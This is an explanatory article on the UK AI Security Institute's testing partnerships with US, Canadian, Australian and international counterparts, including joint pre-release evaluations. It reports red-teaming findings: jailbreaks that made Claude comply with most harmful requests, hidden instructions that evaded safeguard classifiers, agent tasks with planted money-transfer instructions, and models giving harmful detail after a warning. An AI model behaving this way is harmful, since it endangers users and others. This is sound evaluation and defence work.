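# UK AI Safety Institute partnerships with US and other national institutes

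## The institutes and what their two-country agreements promise

The AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing and researching advanced AI. Its staff examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before developers release them, and look for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and kept the abbreviation AISI when its name changed in 2025. Since 2024 the British government has signed agreements for the institute to work with counterparts in the United States, Canada and Australia. The institute also coordinates an international network of ten members. The American counterpart, a testing unit inside the US Commerce Department, also started as an AI Safety Institute. It has since changed its name twice, so it is called "the US body" here.

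### Bletchley Park and the two institutes

Both bodies date from the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, told the summit that the United States would set up an AI safety institute. According to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, she also committed it to a formal partnership with the British one. Her department's announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), put the new institute under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its job was to develop standards for testing AI models, provide researchers with test environments, and coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries.

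On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to discuss testing. The chair's record of the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), contains most of what the later agreements promise. Governments would work towards shared testing methods, explore secondments (staff loans between bodies) and pass test results to other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. These commitments were already hedged, with the governments mostly writing that they "plan to" do these things.

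The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties rather than a pass/fail test. The institute would not certify systems as safe, and companies would still decide whether to release their models.

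In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described four ways of testing models. Testers can put a large automated set of questions to a model for a broad but shallow reading; on one set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or break its safeguards. "Human uplift" studies measure how much more a person with bad intentions could do with the model than with existing tools such as a web search. Agent evaluations test the model on longer tasks in which it makes plans and uses software semi-independently. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. A foreign counterpart can therefore repeat a British test only if the institute shares material that it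 withholds from almost everyone else.

Both institutes need access to developers' models to do this work, and neither received a legal power to demand it. The British department acknowledged in the institute's founding paper that the work would depend on access to frontier systems, and it planned to ask companies to extend to the institute the priority access they had pledged to the Taskforce. In the United States, NIST is a standards agency with no regulatory power over AI developers, and the Commerce Department pointed to the voluntary safety commitments that leading American companies had made in July 2023. Government testing therefore depends on developers granting access voluntarily, and they may stop doing so.

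The British government has since put some of this goodwill in writing. Under the *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is expressly voluntary and not legally binding. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It listed the lack of a power to require access among ten gaps in British AI law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, likewise observe that only legislation could end the institute's reliance on the companies' goodwill. Even a British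 law might not reach far enough, because, as the committee also noted, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China. This largely explains why the British government wanted an agreement with the United States first.

The institute's remit has since shifted. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but the same announcement took bias and freedom of speech out of its focus. A year earlier the institute had published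 an experiment on such bias, in which a language model advised a teenager interested in French and history to become a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. The AI Now Institute, a research group, criticised the new partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), arguing that frontier models in national security settings carry serious risks of their own. For foreign partners, cooperation with London on "AI safety" now covered less of what the phrase had meant in 2023.

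### The UK–US memorandum of 1 April 2024

Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, then UK Technology Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Such memoranda record what governments intend to do together and normally have no legal force. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the partnership took effect immediately. The memorandum's full text does not appear to be public. The next day, the UK government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a one-page note of "key elements" whose web page shows no update since. Donelan gave Parliament the same list of activities two weeks later, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

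The first item on the list is a shared approach to evaluations, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind them. Without one, two teams that write their own question sets and build their own agent tasks will produce scores that nobody can compare, and they will have little reason to trust each other's results. But the note does not specify how much the two approaches must have in common, so almost any contact would satisfy it.

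Next comes a promise to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is the only item with an end point, and an outsider can check it. It is also modest. Anyone can use a publicly accessible model, so the two institutes could keep the promise without privileged access from any developer. The governments named no model and no date, and they did not undertake to publish the result. (British and American testers later went beyond it and examined models together before release.)

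The institutes intend to collaborate on research to advance knowledge of frontier models and bring the two countries' policies on AI safety and security closer together. The note lists no projects or budget.

The broadest clause covers information, which the institutes intend to share "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. A developer that lets one institute test an unreleased model can use the contract to restrict who else sees the findings, in which case the institute needs the company's consent to share them with its partner. Access is voluntary, so the institute also needs the company's consent to test the model at all.

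Last, the institutes intend to "explore" personnel exchanges, which a single meeting could satisfy. But the US Commerce Department's subheading listed expert personnel exchanges among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says that the agreement enables "expert talent transfers" and that the two institutes also agree to share model access. Neither the published note nor Donelan's list mentions sharing model access. The unpublished text may include it, or the institute may have been describing a hope on its web page. The difference matters because shared access could mean that a company's permission to one institute applied to both, but nobody outside the two governments can settle the question without the full text.

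The note describes every activity on the list only as something the two sides "intend" to do. It has no deadline, budget, review date or withdrawal procedure, and it doesn't state the memorandum's legal status. Comparable documents give a fair idea of what the full text would contain. The UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), a memorandum on computing power that Britain and Canada signed two months earlier, ends with a clause stating that it is not legally binding and carries no financial obligations.

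A fuller model is the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), whose whole text is public. It creates no legal rights or obligations. Each side pays its own costs, disputes go to consultation and never to a court, and either side may leave on six months' notice. The UK–US memorandum very probably has no more legal force than these two. Whether it has a notice period is unknown, but a government that lost interest could stop doing the work either way.

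### Canada: a fuller promise and a thin record

Seven weeks after the American signing, Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's science minister, agreed a partnership. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists a new secondments initiative, shared priority access to Britain's new computing resource, and a joint research programme on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the social systems where people use AI, as distinct from making the model itself safer.

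The ministers also used firmer verbs in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The two countries "will put measures in place" for secondments and for sharing computing power, and the UK institute "will share" its allocation of priority time on the AI Research Resource. This national pool of specialised computers includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, and the institute needs such machines for research and evaluations. The ministers also intended to involve the US body in the research on systemic safety and to work towards a UK–Canada memorandum on AI safety.

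Britain had offered staff exchanges and computer time to a Canadian institute that did not yet exist. According to the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), the Canadian government announced the institute six months later, in November 2024.

Joint research is the 2024 promise with the best evidence behind it. BetaKit reported in *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* that the Canadian institute pledged 1 million Canadian dollars in 2025 to the Alignment Project, the UK institute's fund for research into making AI systems reliably behave as people intend. The fund then totalled 29 million Canadian dollars, including money from other partners such as Amazon's cloud business. According to the UK government, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for cloud computing credits. Few agreements of this kind have evidence of one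 country funding a programme led by the other, as this one does. However, the ministers had described a different programme, on systemic safety, which concerns the society around a model, while alignment research concerns the model's behaviour.

There is no known public record of a secondment between the two institutes, or of Canadian researchers using the British institute's computing allocation. Either may have happened without an announcement, since governments seldom publicise the loan of one researcher. The promised memorandum on AI safety is also missing from the public record. British and Canadian ministers did sign a memorandum in Montréal in December 2025, but it covered digital government and the digital economy, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025). On AI safety, the two sides declared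 only that their institutes would continue to collaborate.

The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. The two governments issued nearly identical statements, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The partners are now "exploring" staff exchanges, which suggests that no exchange scheme had been running for the previous two years. They are also only exploring coordinated evaluations, which sound like the centrepiece of the partnership. The statements no longer mention computing power.

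Other parts of the renewal are stronger than before. Britain and Canada will collaborate on interoperable standards for AI security, so that each country can recognise practices that meet the other's. They will also set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The biggest change is that they may now share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", meaning the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An evaluation that shows how a model helps with a pathogen or a network intrusion is the kind of finding a government would classify, and agreements between science ministries usually exclude such findings. The Australia–Canada memorandum, for example, does not authorise the sharing of classified information.

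### Australia, and the interest of "middle powers"

In April 2026 the UK institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said afterwards that many countries were keen to learn from the institute's work. Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

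Australia signed next, while it was still setting up its own institute. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, concluded the memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the two countries' aims as sharing information on capabilities, risks and testing practice, conducting joint research, and supporting the ten-member network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds a particular interest in cyber-attacks and in how AI can strengthen defences against them, and mentions possible staff exchanges.

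Again, only a summary of the agreement is public, not the text. The same Australian department had published its full memorandum with Canada less than three months earlier, so this kind of document does not need to be secret.

### The drafter's choices

Writing such an agreement means deciding how broad to make it, what information the parties may share, whether to move people or machines, and whether to name a specific task. The published versions of the four texts compare as follows.

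| | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Canada, May 2024 | UK–Canada, October 2026 | UK–Australia, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Evaluations, research, standards | Testing expertise, systemic safety, standards | Security standards, resilience, technical exchange | Capabilities and risks, testing practice, research |
| Information | All activities, within law and contracts | Expertise; work on standards | Frontier risks and methods; Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Capabilities, risks, research findings |
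| Staff | "Explore" exchanges | New secondments initiative | "Exploring" exchanges | Exchanges possible |
| Computing power | No sharing mentioned | Share of UK institute's priority access | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Task an outsider could check | One joint test of a public model | A secondment scheme, shared computing, a memorandum; no dates | None with an end point | None with an end point |

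All four agreements are broad, and there is a decent argument for that. AI changes faster than ministers can redraft an agreement, and a memorandum from early 2024 that listed particular tests would have been out of date within a year. The drawback is that a broad agreement can hardly fail, since any contact between the institutes counts as carrying it out.

People and computing power are harder to promise because a small institute that lends a good evaluator loses that person's work for months, and its own researchers cannot use supercomputer time given to a partner. The 2024 agreement with Canada is the only one in which a government offered both, and it has the largest gap between its wording and the public record. The American memorandum used weaker verbs throughout but included one task that the institutes could finish and others could verify. In this small sample, strong wording has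 been a poor predictor of delivery.

The Australia–Canada memorandum shows how deadlines can make a non-binding agreement more effective. The two sides must name the officials in charge within 30 days of its taking effect and write a joint work plan within 180 days. Neither step has legal force, but an official who misses a deadline has to explain why. However, the parties do not have to publish the plan, so outsiders are less likely than the parties themselves to notice a missed deadline. None of the published versions of Britain's own agreements has even this much of a timetable.

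## How British and American testers examined models together

In their memorandum, the British and American institutes promised one test of a public model. By the end of 2024 they had gone further and examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release. They published a long technical report on each. AI has advanced so much that the scores are now of historical interest, but the reports show in detail how two governments can test a model together.

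### The procedure, from access to publication

Testing starts with the developer's permission. In June 2024 only the UK institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and it shared its results with the US body, according to the model card quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post. That August the US body reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with the UK institute on its safety recommendations to the companies, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). By May 2026 it had renegotiated both agreements and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Permission can also lapse. In 2026 Washington asked American developers to withhold unreleased models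 from the UK institute, but it has since reversed that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The institutes then decide who tests what. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two then called themselves, listed four subjects: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Both institutes worked on all four, but each "ran independent tests" and consulted the other about methods and how to interpret the results. They mostly shared technical tools. Both used the same basic agent design, in which software sends the model a task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out on an isolated virtual computer, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. US AISI ran its cyber and machine-learning tasks in Inspect,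 a testing framework that UK AISI had released publicly in April 2024.

Next, the testers choose comparison models that people can already use, to see what the new model adds. For Claude, they chose the June version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The testers tuned their agents mainly to the two Claude versions. This lowered the risk of missing a jump in dangerous ability but made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair.

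Before the full run, staff try the tests on a separate set of practice tasks and check the output for faults in the set-up, because a broken tool can make a capable model look weak. They then fix the prompts and the virtual environment, run all the tests, and review the results. Both institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before release, but the reports do not record whether either company changed anything. The institutes published the Claude report four weeks after the model's release and the o1 report 13 days after. Neither report includes a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

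### Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. For the cyber tests, a score is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber competition challenges | US body | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber, "technical non-expert" level | UK institute | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
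| Cyber, "apprentice" level | UK institute | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US body | 57% (48% or 46%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK institute | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Machine-learning tasks | UK institute | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| General reasoning | UK institute | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

(Where the table has two figures, the report's summary and its results section disagree.)

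The UK institute's cyber set had 47 tasks. In each one, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. Fifteen tasks came from a public competition. Experts wrote the other 32 privately, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. Most tasks were at the two easiest levels, so the set could reveal little about the upper limit of a strong model's abilities.

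The US body used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. No model in either report solved any of the 16 challenges that took the fastest team more than 75 minutes. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also read the transcripts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

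The American and British cyber tests of o1 gave different results. In the American test, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. In the British test, it did no better than the upgraded Claude, and at the easier level it did worse. A government that had only one set of results would have formed a different view of the model, which is a good argument for having two teams.

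Gaps of a few points between models in the table mean very little, because the tests were small and the same model's scores varied between rounds. Claude scored 57% on the American machine-learning test in November and 49% in December, after the testers had changed the limits on steps and attempts. On the British apprentice-level tasks, it went from solving 5 of 14 (36%) to 6 of 13 (46%).

The US institute tested the models on 1,166 multiple-choice biology questions about practical laboratory work and compared their scores with those of PhD-level experts. Claude fell short of the experts on cloning, lab protocols and scientific figures, matched them on tables, and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. o1 scored below the experts on everything except tables. For the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions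 as open-ended ones. Most scores dropped, so the models had probably done better on the multiple-choice versions by eliminating wrong answers. The UK institute withheld its biology findings on both models.

For software and AI development, the US body gave the models nine machine-learning problems and scored the results from 0% (the starting solution) to 100% (the best human result). The UK institute used 14 families of tasks, ranging from quick questions to a job that takes an expert about six hours. It acknowledged that in the Claude test it had not run some tasks the intended number of times and might have counted some technical breakdowns as failures by the model.

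Only the Claude report covers safeguards. Both teams used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The US institute found that variants of publicly known jailbreaks made Claude comply with most harmful requests in every category. One attack used by the UK institute raised Claude's compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 13% to 84%, and the institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. The weakness of Claude's safeguards is the firmest finding in either report, because two teams reached it using different attacks. Both institutes noted that other models of the time were similarly vulnerable.

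The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for release, which may be why they did not report on its safeguards. It also made errors when calling tools and formatting answers. The testers adapted their agents and reran all the tests, but the problem probably still lowered some scores. On a British task with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might have done better.

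### Work on safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and continued to work with its British counterpart. On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with both bodies. The testers had spent months looking for weaknesses and reporting them to the companies' engineers, whereas the 2024 tests had mainly scored a model once.

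OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate jobs. The US body examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, first with early access and later by attacking the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

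The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the models without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations for misuse. The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of its filters. According to OpenAI, by the end the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger, and an attack that worked everywhere required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The testers had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including immunity from account bans, so their findings don't directly measure how exposed the public product was.

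Anthropic had both bodies test its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found that hidden instructions and disguised requests could get past early versions. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and, in one case, redesigned its safeguard architecture to address a whole class of them. It credits the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which body found what.

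NIST, the US body's parent agency, later described the research as "completed in partnership with" the UK institute in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). The UK institute also called the collaboration successful in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But at OpenAI, the two bodies seem to have divided the work, each taking a different problem. Almost all the details come from the companies, which have an interest in reporting that flaws were found and fixed. Neither company published scores that would let a reader check how much the safeguards had improved.

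### The Kimi K3 test of July 2026

The o1 test is the most recent published joint UK–US test of an unreleased model. UK AISI's publication list, which runs to late October 2026, includes one later joint model test with the US body, but that model had already been released.

The model was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that allow anyone to run it on their own computers, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI issued their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (2026). The timing was useful because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

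Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after being given initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it achieved no full exploits, while the leading American models achieved 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US body had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, without a British partner. With Kimi K3, the two governments carried out the joint testing specified in their 2024 memorandum, more than two years after signing it.

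According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the two institutes also helped the security company Gray Swan build a recurring public contest in which participants try to trick AI agents into harmful actions such as leaking private data. This is looser cooperation than the joint tests in the 2024 reports, because members of the public supply the attacks.

### Checking whether a test was joint

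The British and American teams mostly used different material in their joint tests. Both took harmful questions from HarmBench, a public collection, when they tested Claude's safeguards, but there was little other overlap. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and quoted a description of the work as "separate but complementary tests". Parallel testing can reveal what one team's method misses, but it does not produce the comparable scores that the memorandum's shared approach to evaluations was meant to bring.

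It also matters when the testers had access, and to which version. Before release, a developer can still delay a model or strengthen its safeguards. After release, it can only fix a model that people are already using, and if it has published the weights, it can't fix the copies people have downloaded. Results from an early version, like the one tested for o1, may not apply to the model the public gets.

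A short test is better at showing what a model can do than what it can't, because testers with more time might get a higher score by using better tools and prompts. Both 2024 reports give the length of access only as a "limited period", without the number of days. The UK institute wrote that time constraints had prevented it from assessing the upper limit of o1's abilities.

Finally, the results should be public, with the name of the body that ran each test. The 2024 reports do this for everything except the British biology findings. There may be good security reasons to withhold those, but outsiders can see only the American results on biology.

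## Joint testing by ten members: the International Network

When the British and American institutes examined Claude and o1, they mostly ran different tests, so they seldom learned whether two teams would get the same score from the same test. The International Network, a larger group of governments that Britain now coordinates, has worked on that question since 2024.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

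The plan for the group dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States said they aimed to build an international network. They wanted their testing methods to be interoperable, so that one institute could use another's tests and understand its results. The work "may include" exchanging evaluations, sharing information about models' risks and monitoring safety incidents.

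The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's launch in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The United States became its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not been a party to the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had been parties to it but did not become members in their own right.

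The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities: advancing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, building common best practices for testing, working out shared ways to interpret test results, and involving countries at all levels of development. The members' stated aim was "technical alignment", which here means agreement on methods. The Network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release, and a member that ignores its advice faces no penalty. Most of the commitments also include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

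### One model, three scores

Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used three benchmarks, which are standard question sets with known answers: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension, including questions that the text cannot answer) and MMMLU (general knowledge in fourteen languages). The testers knew that strong models already did very well on the first two. They didn't mind, because they wanted to study the process of testing and not the model. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results:

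| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% at first) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

The surprising scores were in mathematics, where all three teams showed the model eight solved problems before each question and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower than the American team's.

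To find out why, the teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could produce and to the parser, the code that picks the final answer out of that text. A model that hits the limit before it finishes its working never states its answer, and a parser that expects a different format may pick up the wrong number or none, so correct work can be marked wrong. Once the teams had aligned these two choices, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, a change of about one question in sixteen. Singapore alone would have had little reason to suspect a fault, since 89.9% is a plausible score.

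The gap on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. The teams had varied their prompts on purpose, and the American team, which spent extra time refining its instructions, scored more than nine points above the British team. The American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score is closer to what it does with a basic request. The institutes concluded that testers should report a range of scores across different prompts and agree on their methods before they start.

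Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples only in English. Members agreed that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, published in February 2025, addressed the language problem. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Singapore ran the main tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the full results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking.

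Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. But on privacy, English scored below several other languages.

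A separate AI model also graded every answer so that the institutes could check whether automated grading was reliable. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the tested model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained the practical requirements and suggested consulting a professional. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

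Human reviewers also had trouble agreeing, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Even with a perfect translation, the right answer could depend on the country. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

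In another strand, on cybersecurity, the UK institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench and a French benchmark. This time the members agreed on all the prompts in advance, which made the review faster and the answers easier to compare, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Agents, where even a "fail" is hard to define

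In July 2025 the members published their largest exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyber-attacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi had been added, and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. All the tools were simulated.

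The agents passed far fewer tests than the chatbots had. The larger model passed 46% on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the smaller one averaged 23%. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing to help or being unable to use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. Dangerous behaviour and incompetence need different remedies, and a more capable agent might make fewer tool errors while doing more harm.

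The automated graders also did worse. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human reviewers failed it for partial compliance, but some automated graders passed it because it had not finished. Reviewers also had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Institutes that decide this differently will give the same behaviour different scores.

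For the cyber strand, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two benchmarks, starting from the same settings and changing one at a time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, one model became less accurate as the testers raised its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, while the other's accuracy barely changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

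Together, the exercises show that institutes can get different results from the same test because of software faults, prompts, settings, translation, local law or reviewers' judgement. Sharing code fixes the software faults fairly easily, but differences of judgement take much longer to settle and matter more as tests move from maths problems to the behaviour of agents.

The American role shrank over the same period. The US body co-led the pilot and contributed analysis to the cyber strand of the language exercise, but the United States is not listed as a participant in the agent exercise. It did attend the Vancouver meeting where members published the results, according to the Australian government.

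### San Diego and the loss of the word "safety"

In December 2025 the US body, by then called CAISI, hosted the members in San Diego. They confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology.

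Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the network's renaming as the latest of several, after the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" earlier that year. A few weeks before the network's renaming, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) had argued that Britain was turning away from AI safety to align itself with new American priorities. Its main evidence was that both governments had refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

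Both readings have some merit. The joint exercises had been about methods from the start, so the new name describes the work more accurately than the old one. But the 2024 mission statement included understanding risks and minimising harm, while the 2025 announcement omits both and presents measurement as a way to build trust and speed up adoption. The new name may also have made it easier for the US body to stay. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

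### The best-practice document of July 2026

The San Diego meeting also produced a list of eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the members published in February 2026. The points were general, such as having a clear objective and reporting uncertainty. Britain then led the members in turning them into detailed guidance, which they completed in time for their July meeting in Seoul.

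The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for "third-party evaluators", outside bodies that test models for governments and businesses. It covers existing automated tests. It recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then choose a benchmark that fits. They should also check that the benchmark isn't too easy and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

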